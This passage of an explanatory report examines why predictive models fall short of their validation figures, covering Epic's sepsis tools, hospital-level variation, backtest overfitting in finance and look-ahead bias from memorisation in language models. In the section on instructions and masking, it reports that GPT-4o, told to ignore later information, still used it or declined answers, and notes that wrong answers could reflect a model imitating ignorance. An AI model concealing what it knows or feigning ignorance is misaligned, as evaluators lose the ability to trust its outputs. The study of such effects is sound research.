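The first version also used antibiotics as an input, which makes it hard to tell whether an alert contains new information. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00, takes a blood culture and orders antibiotics. At 2:20 the model registers the antibiotics and raises its score enough to trigger an alert. At 3:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A validation that compares the alert with the formal criteria will count this as a 40-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert.

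Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They calculated the model's performance on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
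| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With predictions made after such an order removed, the model was no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was about the same as the overall sepsis rate of 4.9%, so an alert gave staff almost no information about a patient's risk of sepsis.

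Antibiotics can't account for the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when there is less information about the patient. The Epic model fell by 15 points and the simple one by 9, so reliance on doctors' actions may explain about 6 points of the Epic model's drop. The researchers offer the role of antibiotics only as a hypothesis, since they could not retrain Epic's model without antibiotics as an input.

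All the figures in the table come from one model at one hospital, yet they range from very good to useless. The difference is due to leaky evaluation, not distribution shift. The test included information that came from the doctor, which raised the score but would have been no use to the doctor, who already had it.

Performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of the model's first version at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of encounters) had the lowest AUROCs, and the two where it was rarest (4.0% and 4.8%) both had an AUROC of 0.72. Since a change in prevalence alone can't change AUROC, patients with and without sepsis must have been harder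 to tell apart at the hospitals with the most sepsis, or the hospitals must have recorded or treated patients differently.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. It also uses a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. An Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* said doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped the company choose this definition.

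Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
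|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median stay without sepsis (days) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. It gave roughly three to seven false alerts for each correct one, compared with six to thirteen for the first version.

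It also seems to have mostly fixed the timing problem. AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For the patients it correctly flagged, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

The required score varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Part of this variation comes from retraining the model at each site, which changes what its scores mean.

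The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers left them out because the model is unreliable in that hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there would be about 42%.

The comparison between versions may also slightly favour the new one, because only the new version sent alerts during the study while the old one ran in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the new version's alerts could have led more patients to meet the definition, which would make the alerts look more accurate. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

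Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the new version on 31,951 hospital encounters at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area without showing anyone the scores. The AUROC was 0.86, so the improvement does not depend on alerts influencing doctors. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, yet its result was in the middle of the range for the four systems that had. This suggests that a good part of the improvement came from the new definition, inputs or algorithm rather than local tuning. Measuring what tuning adds would require testing the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

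### The effect of prevalence

For an alarm with sensitivity s and specificity c, in a population where a share π has the disease,

PPV = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Oregon's alarm had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. At Oregon's 6.4% rate of sepsis, 640 of 10,000 patients would have sepsis, and the alarm would sound for 384 of them. It would also sound for 1,123 of the 9,360 patients without sepsis, giving a PPV of about 25%, or one correct alert in four. If the alarm kept the same sensitivity and specificity among 10,000 patients with MetroHealth's 1.8% rate of sepsis, it would give 108 correct alerts and 1,178 false ones, and its PPV would be about 8%, or one correct alert in twelve.

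MetroHealth's actual PPV was 20%, because its specificity was 96%. Specificity was probably high because most patients went home within a few hours, which makes sepsis rare but also makes the patients without it easy to recognise. The new version recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who leaves after five hours has far fewer chances to trigger a false alarm than one who stays for a week. Because specificity rose as prevalence fell, a calculation that changed only prevalence would have underestimated PPV. The same calculation can overestimate it at a hospital that takes in sicker patients, where sepsis is more common but the other patients look more like those who have it.

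Short visits also make the old and new results hard to compare. The 2021 validation covered patients admitted to hospital, while the 2026 one included everyone seen in the emergency department. On this broader group, the first version of the model reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one health system, above Epic's own range. The model had not improved since 2021, but the comparison now included many relatively healthy people, and the definition of sepsis had changed.

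### Which predictions and which definition

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much patient mix can affect measured performance. They trained the new version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, another Boston group, and tested it silently on 198,494 later ones. By the Sepsis-3 definition, AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. About two thirds of all patients went home from the emergency department, and they are easy to rank below seriously ill patients. The lower figure is closer to measuring what a ward doctor needs from the model, which is to identify the admitted patients who will develop sepsis.

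They also scored the same predictions by two other official definitions. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, and 0.85 under the one its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Changing the definition moved the result by 9 points, nearly as much as the 10-point gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report figures for the same model that differ this much, even if both are correct.

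Sepsis models score each patient repeatedly, but most validations use only the patient's highest score and test whether it passed the threshold before sepsis began. Tuttle and colleagues compared this method with one that tested predictions throughout the stay. At each hour, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 under the hourly test. PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for every correct one from 6 to 24.

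Both methods have flaws. The test with one score per patient ignores false alarms that came too early, while the hourly test counts a patient's continuing high score as a new false alarm every hour. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later alert that would have been correct.

The hourly result at Tufts is much lower than similar figures elsewhere. When predictions were scored individually, AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems over a 12-hour window and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham over eight hours. Part of the gap may come from the lack of local tuning, and part from the method. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged over the hours. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so scoring new arrivals higher raises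 a model's AUROC when all hours are pooled, but not in the hourly test.

### Epic's other tools

Sepsis may be an unusually difficult case, because doctors disagree about what it is. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The review combined the results for the five tools that had more than one study. Its sepsis figures are for the first version of Epic's sepsis tool.

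| Tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Combined result | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Every combined result is below Epic's figure, though the deterioration tool almost matched it. A tool for predicting death in intensive care also came close, scoring 0.89 in its only outside study, compared with Epic's 0.90. Not all of Epic's products, therefore, transfer poorly.

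Some of the shortfall comes from who was in the studies. The lowest readmission score, 0.51, came from a study of 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. The end-of-life tool had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 in two studies that included only cancer patients, but 0.82 in a third study of more than 200,000 older adults. Seriously ill patients are harder to rank by risk than a general population, which also includes easy comparisons between sick and healthy people. The lower figures still matter to a cancer clinic, because its patients resemble those in the two cancer studies.

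Averages are also a poor guide to how a tool will perform at a particular hospital. For all five tools, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The nine hospitals with the first sepsis model all ran the same product, but a hospital that relied on the combined figure of 0.65 could have got anything from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues suspect the true results are even worse, because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing ones.

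### The case for local checks

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) conclude from results like these, in *All models are local*, that medicine should stop treating external validation as the decisive test. A study at another hospital shows how a model performed there in those years, but can't establish how it will perform at a third hospital. Researchers also often choose the hospital because its data are available, not because it resembles the places where people will use the model.

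Youssef and colleagues' argument depends partly on the difference between biology and operations. A high lactate level means much the same in any hospital, but an order for a lactate test does not, because one hospital may test every feverish patient and another only those who look very ill. A model that uses such "operational inputs" has learned one hospital's practices. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients, care and record-keeping differ so much. Even clinics with similar patients may differ in their equipment and routines, as Google found when poor lighting spoiled photographs for its eye-screening system in Thailand.

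Under one proposal, each hospital would first run a model without acting on its predictions, so that staff could compare them with outcomes. The hospital would then adjust the model and repeat the check at regular intervals for as long as it uses the model. This routine comes from software companies, which monitor their models continuously.

Small hospitals would struggle to do this. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year and MetroHealth's rate of sepsis would have 180 cases a year. If the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. A monthly check would cover only 15 cases and have a margin of about 25 points, so it would detect only a very large drop in performance. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning the second version. This hospital would need three and a half years to collect that many, and its patients and practices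 might change in the meantime. Such hospitals have to rely on evidence from similar ones, which is again external validation.

Checks also become harder to interpret once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. A model that helps patients can therefore appear to get worse. Hospitals can avoid this problem before launch by running the model without showing staff its alerts. After launch, they can avoid it only by withholding some alerts.

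The 2021 study was needed even though hospitals had been free to test the first version of the model themselves since 2018. Many installed it without testing it, and it took an outside study to show that the developer's figures were a poor guide. Even after that study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. A sensible buyer would use published validations to decide which models to try, and local data to set the threshold and decide whether to switch the model on.

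### Unfamiliar patients or a faulty model

When a model performs poorly in a local check, the hospital needs to know why. The model may be wrong about the kind of patient it was built for, or the hospital may have many patients of a kind the developers rarely saw. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish between these explanations.

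Their method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. The developers train it on their own patients, so it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly. The size of the error therefore measures how unfamiliar a new patient is. The developers can send the trained network to another hospital without sharing any patient records. The hospital then divides its patients into familiar and unfamiliar groups and tests the predictive model on each.

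Suppose a model was 90% accurate where it was built and is 78% accurate at a new hospital, where 40% of patients resemble the original ones. It might be 90% accurate on these familiar patients and 70% accurate on the others, since 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78. In that case the model works as designed, and the hospital could use it for familiar patients while collecting data on the rest. But it might instead be 78% accurate on both groups. Then even familiar patients get worse predictions, and the likely causes are overfitting or a change in how inputs relate to outcomes (concept shift). Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients would help only in the first.

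Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied this to models that predict death after aortic valve replacement through a catheter, using Dutch records of patients who had the procedure. In several comparisons, a model that scored poorly overall still performed as well for some groups of patients as it had in its original tests. In others, a model's overall score was acceptable, but it performed badly enough to matter clinically for some groups.

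The method misses differences that nobody recorded, as does matching sleep-clinic patients with the general public. If the original hospital operated only on patients whom a surgeon judged strong enough, and the new one operates on nearly everyone, the new hospital might blame the model for a difference caused by patient selection. AUROC also tends to fall in any group of similar patients, as it did among cancer patients, so a low AUROC within one group doesn't by itself show that the model is faulty. It would be safer to compare calibration, or to compare the group's AUROC with that of a group from the original hospital whose patients are equally similar to one another.

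### Language models that read hospital records

Language models might transfer better between hospitals because they can read the names of tests and diagnoses in a record. An ordinary model requires each test and diagnosis to have a particular code, so a hospital that uses different codes has to translate them first.

In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by writing out patients' coded records as plain text, using general-purpose language models to convert the text into lists of numbers, and training simple classifiers on those numbers. On 15 tasks with Stanford patients, these classifiers often matched or beat a specialised model that had learned from millions of Stanford records. In data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the specialised model's vocabulary covered only 16% of the medical codes,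 and a language model did better at predicting disease, hospital admission and death.

This is good evidence that language models still work when the coding system changes, but weaker evidence that they still work when the patients change, because a specialised model that can't process most of a record is easy to outperform. The classifiers also still learned from local outcomes, so a hospital with no outcome data could not have used the method.

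Free text reintroduces some of the differences between hospitals. Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, studied how well a language model trained on clinical notes from one health system predicted which patients would return within 30 days. The model did worse at hospitals that had contributed fewer examples, and among patients who were elderly or had many illnesses. Its performance also varied with the length of the notes, which depends more on local habit than on disease. Of the remedies they tried, further training on each hospital's own notes worked best, raising AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%, with the largest gains where data were scarce.

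Broad pretraining seems to reduce the local data a hospital needs. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records* (2024) tested a model trained on coded records from Stanford at a children's hospital in Toronto and a hospital in Boston. The model treats the events in a patient's history much as a language model treats words. After further training on local records, it matched conventional models trained on all the labelled examples while using fewer than 1% of them. For the small hospital with 180 sepsis cases a year, that could make local tuning practical, though it would not shrink the margin of error when the hospital tested the result.

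These studies used models that output a risk score. Hospitals are now more likely to consider a commercial chatbot that reads the whole record and writes an opinion. Exam-style medical questions are a poor substitute for testing such a chatbot on records from several hospitals. A chatbot would also be more prone to the fault in the first Epic model. That model could detect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis only from an order for antibiotics, whereas a language model can read a note that says "possible sepsis, start antibiotics". It would score very well in a test that included the note. A fair test would cut off each record before the first sign of suspicion, as Kamran and colleagues did. Finding that sign would require searching the free text as well as the list of orders.

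## Backtests and live results in finance

Before risking money on a trading strategy, investors usually test it on past prices. In such a backtest, a program moves through the price history day by day, decides what to buy or sell, and records the profit or loss. Because anyone with a price history can backtest thousands of strategies in an afternoon, it is easy to find one that would have made money in the past but hard to know whether it will make money in the future.

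### The best of many worthless strategies

The usual score for a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − safe return) / standard deviation of returns

The safe return is what government debt would have paid. A strategy that beats it by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The long-run ratio for the US stock market is roughly 0.4.

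Suppose a strategy bets each morning on the market rising or falling, based on a coin toss. Its true Sharpe ratio is zero before trading costs. In a backtest of T years, its measured Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years. Someone who simulates many such strategies and keeps the best can expect the following measured Sharpe ratios.

| Strategies tried | Best in a 1-year backtest | Best in 5 years | Best in 20 years |
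|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Over five years, the best of 100 strategies that trade on coin tosses easily beats the stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio, but its expected Sharpe ratio for the sixth year is still zero. The figures in the table are for independent strategies. A thousand versions of one rule with slightly different settings behave much alike, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent ones.

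*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) calls this problem backtest overfitting and proves that a fairly small number of trials is enough to produce an impressive result. Analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried, so an investor who sees a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 can't tell whether it came from the only strategy tested or the best of a hundred.

Holding back the most recent years as a final test helps only if researchers use that test once. If each worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing, a researcher who tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Image researchers also reused one test set for years, but Recht and colleagues found little sign that this had inflated the scores of recent ImageNet models. Finance probably differs because its test results are much noisier. The ImageNet test measures accuracy to well within a percentage point, while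 a five-year backtest measures a Sharpe ratio only to within about 0.9, which is more than the Sharpe ratio of many good strategies.

### Backtests compared with later results

Quantopian was a website where people wrote and backtested trading strategies. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, tested 888 of these strategies on at least six months of market data from after they were written. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios.

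That figure would have been low even without overfitting, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, each backtest covered five years, and nobody had overfitted, backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results. Better evidence of overfitting is that strategies fell further short of their backtests when their creators had run more backtests.

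Professional products show a similar shortfall. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 commercially promoted strategies. According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), the median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in its backtest.

Luck and selection could account for all of this without any change in the market. If true Sharpe ratios average zero and have a standard deviation of τ, then

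expected later Sharpe ratio = backtest Sharpe ratio × τ² / (τ² + 1/T)

With five-year backtests and a τ of 0.27, the expected drop is 73%. An investor who applied this correction would have had a reasonable forecast. But the correction requires knowing how good strategies generally are, and the seller of any one strategy has little reason to reveal that.

### Predictors that fade after publication

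Academic research offers a way to separate overfitting from real changes in the market. Finance journals have published many characteristics that seem to predict which stocks will do well, such as a low price relative to the company's assets. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors through two later periods, one beginning when the data in each predictor's original study ended and the other when that study was published.

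Returns were 26% lower than in the original data during the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Few investors could have known about the predictor before publication, so McLean and Pontiff take 26% as the most that overfitting could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

Trading on a predictor reduces the profit from it by moving the price. If a predictor shows that a stock selling for $100 will probably be worth $102 next month, a buyer can expect to earn 2%. But if many buyers know this, they will bid the price up, perhaps to $101.80, and the next buyer can expect to earn only about 0.2%. This is concept shift, because the same predictor now goes with a smaller return. Here the use of the model caused the shift, whereas using a pneumonia model doesn't change pneumonia.

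If trading is the cause, predictors' returns should decline most where trading is cheap. In an interview about an early version of the study, Fortune (2012) reported that the decline was worst among large, easily traded stocks. The final version also found higher returns in stocks that are riskier or harder to trade. It found that predictors with the highest original returns declined most, but this is weaker evidence because returns inflated by luck would also decline most.

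Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. Quantpedia describes a study of more than two million monthly observations in which the United States was the only country where returns reliably declined after publication. American markets attract more professional traders, which fits the trading explanation. However, researchers found most of these predictors by searching American data. Chance patterns would have inflated the original American returns and then disappeared, but they would not have inflated returns elsewhere. The difference between the periods before and after publication is therefore better evidence of a real change in the market.

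### Banks' models in the pandemic

Lending models face a different kind of shift, because borrowers don't try to outguess them. In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks about how Covid-19 had affected their machine learning. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report that about 35% had seen their models perform worse. They suggest that rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays caused this, and that banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too.

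The survey covered only 26 banks, so 35% is about nine banks. But the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* notes that the 26 held around 88% of all UK bank assets. The answers distinguished only between small and large effects, and Bholat and colleagues caution that they don't show how much the problems affected the banks' finances.

In August 2020 it was also early to judge lending models. A borrower on a payment holiday can't miss a payment, so many banks would not have known which of their recent loans were going bad. They could have noticed that applicants' incomes and spending had changed, but they could not yet have known whether income was still related to default in the same way.

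Smaller banks reported making more use of models from outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warn that banks with the same supplier may all make the same mistake at once. If a shift costs one lender a few percent of its loans, that is an ordinary business loss, but the same error at ten lenders could restrict credit across the economy.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It made sellers a quick offer, did minor repairs and resold the house a few months later, so its profit depended on predicting the resale price. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had just written down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house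 prices.

The model does seem to have been partly at fault. American house prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, and then their growth slowed. A forecast that extended the spring's growth into the autumn would have been too high for almost every house, so buying more houses would not have averaged out the error.

Zillow's managers decided how much money to risk on the forecasts. The company bought about 9,700 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold about 3,000. A shortage of builders delayed repairs, so Zillow had to hold houses for longer and forecast further ahead. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow, eager to catch up with its rival Opendoor, had paid well above its own algorithm and analysts' estimates. If so, a perfect model would not have prevented the losses on those purchases. Opendoor faced the same slowdown in 2021 and stayed in business, though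 it lost more than $1 billion in 2022.

Some of the loss may also have come from owners being more likely to accept offers that were too high. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and a model that is right on average values one at $280,000 and the other at $320,000. If the company offers those prices, the first owner will probably refuse and the second will accept, so the company overpays by $20,000 for the only house it buys. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this problem because they include the houses whose owners would refuse, and across all houses the model shows no bias.

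### Look-ahead bias inside a language model

Language models add a fault that older trading models did not have, because their training text may describe events that happened after the period being tested. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A reader at the time might have found it optimistic, but a language model trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. A backtest that sold housing shares on the model's advice would show a profit that nobody could have earned that way in 2007.

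Look-ahead bias occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available on the test date. Researchers can keep it out of an ordinary trading model by deleting all data from after that date. Deleting later text from a language model's prompt is not enough, because the model already learned the later information in training. Training data contaminates coding tests in the same way.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how much GPT-4o had memorized by asking it for past economic figures and prices, giving it only a name and a date. They also showed it front-page Wall Street Journal headlines and asked when each had appeared. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

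| Question | Before October 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (average error) | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Economic growth (average error) | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 closing level (average error) | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500, direction since the day before | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| Year of the headlines | 98.5% right | 28.8% right |

The later samples are small, and the growth figures cover only six quarters. But nobody can forecast the daily direction of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with 80% accuracy. The earlier results must therefore come mostly from memory.

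The choice of measure can hide a drop in performance after the cut-off. When the prompt included the two previous closing levels, GPT-4o predicted the index's direction correctly 80.8% of the time before the cut-off and 54.4% after, but its average error rose only from 0.50% to 0.64%. Errors that small are not evidence of skill, because the index usually moves by less than 1% a day and repeating the previous day's level would give errors of a similar size.

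Memory was strongest for large companies and recent years. In the decade before the cut-off, GPT-4o got the direction of monthly price changes right 79.5% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 48.6% for the smallest. A backtest on a few famous technology stocks is therefore especially likely to suffer from look-ahead bias.

Recall could be greater than these tests show. GPT-4o's prices were off by an average of 0.4% for Meta and 36% for Apple. Apple has a much longer price history, but it has also split its shares several times, while Meta had never done so. GPT-4o may have remembered Apple's old prices as adjusted for later splits, which these tests would count as a large error.

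### Instructions and masking

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked, for each quarter, whether economic growth had exceeded 2.5%. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When the instruction was repeated in the question, it declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on nine of the other 13.

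The second result looks better but is no easier to interpret. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that one can't tell from outputs like these how a model would have done without the later information. This is because a right answer may come from skill or memory, while a wrong one may come from a lack of skill or from the model imitating someone who doesn't know the answer.

Another remedy is masking, which removes names, dates and numbers from the text, but it works badly on long documents. GPT-4o identified the company in every masked earnings call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of those from large companies overall, and 31% of those from small ones. It was much worse at dating the calls, with the correct quarter for only 2% of Meta's. A model that identifies the company but not the quarter can't retrieve that month's share price, but its forecasts may still favour a company whose success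 over the decade appeared in its training data.

Masking seems to work fairly well on single headlines. GPT-4o identified the company in masked headlines about the largest companies 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that random guessing would score 1.4%, but always naming the company with the most headlines would score 7.0%, so the masked text helped the model little.

Masking can also remove information that a forecaster would legitimately use. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) warns that it may damage the meaning of the text. However, masking doesn't always lower performance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which masked headlines gave better forecasts than the originals, even within the training period. This is probably because a model's general associations with a company interfere with its assessment of the news.

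*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes to measure the bias instead of removing it. Researchers first ask the model whether a stock rose or fell on a given date, to estimate how likely it is to remember the outcome. They then test whether its forecasts are more accurate for the outcomes it probably remembers:

return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

A positive d suggests that memory is helping. The method suits any forecasting study, but it can't fully separate memory from other differences. For example, a model remembers large companies best, and news may affect their prices differently than smaller companies' prices.

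### Longer backtests of trading agents

Several research teams have built agents that read news and prices and decide whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Many of their published tests repeat old mistakes. FinMem tests its agent on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents uses three stocks over three months. Both the stocks and the dates are easy to choose with hindsight.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a system for testing such agents more fairly. It covers 2004 to 2024 and picks stocks by fixed rules from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later failed.

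FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla stock over six months. A rerun over the same period gave 0.93 with GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. The original paper left out details such as trading costs, which may explain some of the difference. Even 2.68 would have been weak evidence, because the margin of error on a six-month Sharpe ratio is about 2.8 either way.

The longer tests compared the agents with holding the stocks and with ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that extrapolates from past prices. The results are averages over individual stocks.

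| Strategy | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Annual return | Rising stocks: Sharpe ratio | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |

Neither agent beat buy and hold on return per unit of risk. FinMem traded so often that its commissions, relative to its size, were five to nine times FinAgent's. FinAgent had the highest return on rising stocks, and Li, Kim and colleagues estimate that 6.6 points a year of this did not come from the market's rise. They describe the estimate as statistically insignificant. Its p-value of 0.345 implies a range from about −7 to +20 points, so the test can't rule out either skill or harm.

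Li, Kim and colleagues also conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too bold when they fall. The conclusion about falling markets rests on little data, because they define a falling market as a calendar year in which the S&P 500 loses at least 20%, and 2008 seems to be the only such year in the period they study.

GPT-4o's training data covered nearly all of these 20 years, so look-ahead bias should have helped the agents. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that the agents' failure to win despite this makes the result stronger. Their argument is mostly convincing, though the study of masked headlines suggests that what a model learned about a company in training can also hurt its performance. Both agents ran on models from 2024, and a newer model might trade better.

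### Returns after the training cut-off

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents based on GPT-4o, including FinMem and FinAgent, on periods before and after the model's training cut-off. The agents traded stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, in the middle six months of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market rose by a similar amount in each period, 13.8% and then 13.4%, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

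Li, Zeng and colleagues say that returns collapsed to a "statistical zero", but a 50% drop leaves half the return. The comparison is also less conclusive than it looks because two half-years with similar market returns can differ in volatility or in which stocks did well. The five agents shared one language model and one set of stocks, so their results are closer to one test than to five. Running a strategy without a language model through the same two periods would show how much of the drop came from the market. A model whose training data covered 2024 would provide another check.

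Their other experiments support the memory explanation more directly. In a quiz about market events from January 2022 to June 2023, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 averaged 85% to 93% on each type of question. The researchers also trained two small models on stock data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, but both models' forecasting accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

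Li, Zeng and colleagues also replaced the news and prices shown to the agents with altered versions. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' decisions stayed the same, which the researchers take as proof of memorisation. This figure is hard to interpret because an agent that usually chooses to hold would also make mostly the same decisions.

The two studies seem to conflict, since *Profit Mirage* finds large profits in the remembered period and FINSABER finds none over 20 remembered years. Uneven recall may explain the difference, because GPT-4o remembers large companies in recent years best. *Profit Mirage* tested well-known technology stocks in 2021, while FINSABER included many older and less famous stocks.

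### Models trained only on the past

A more thorough remedy is to train a new language model only on text from before a chosen date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trains a series of such models and uses them to predict the next day's stock returns from news. One of them, ChronoBERT, achieves a Sharpe ratio comparable to that of leading models without date limits, so the paper concludes that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

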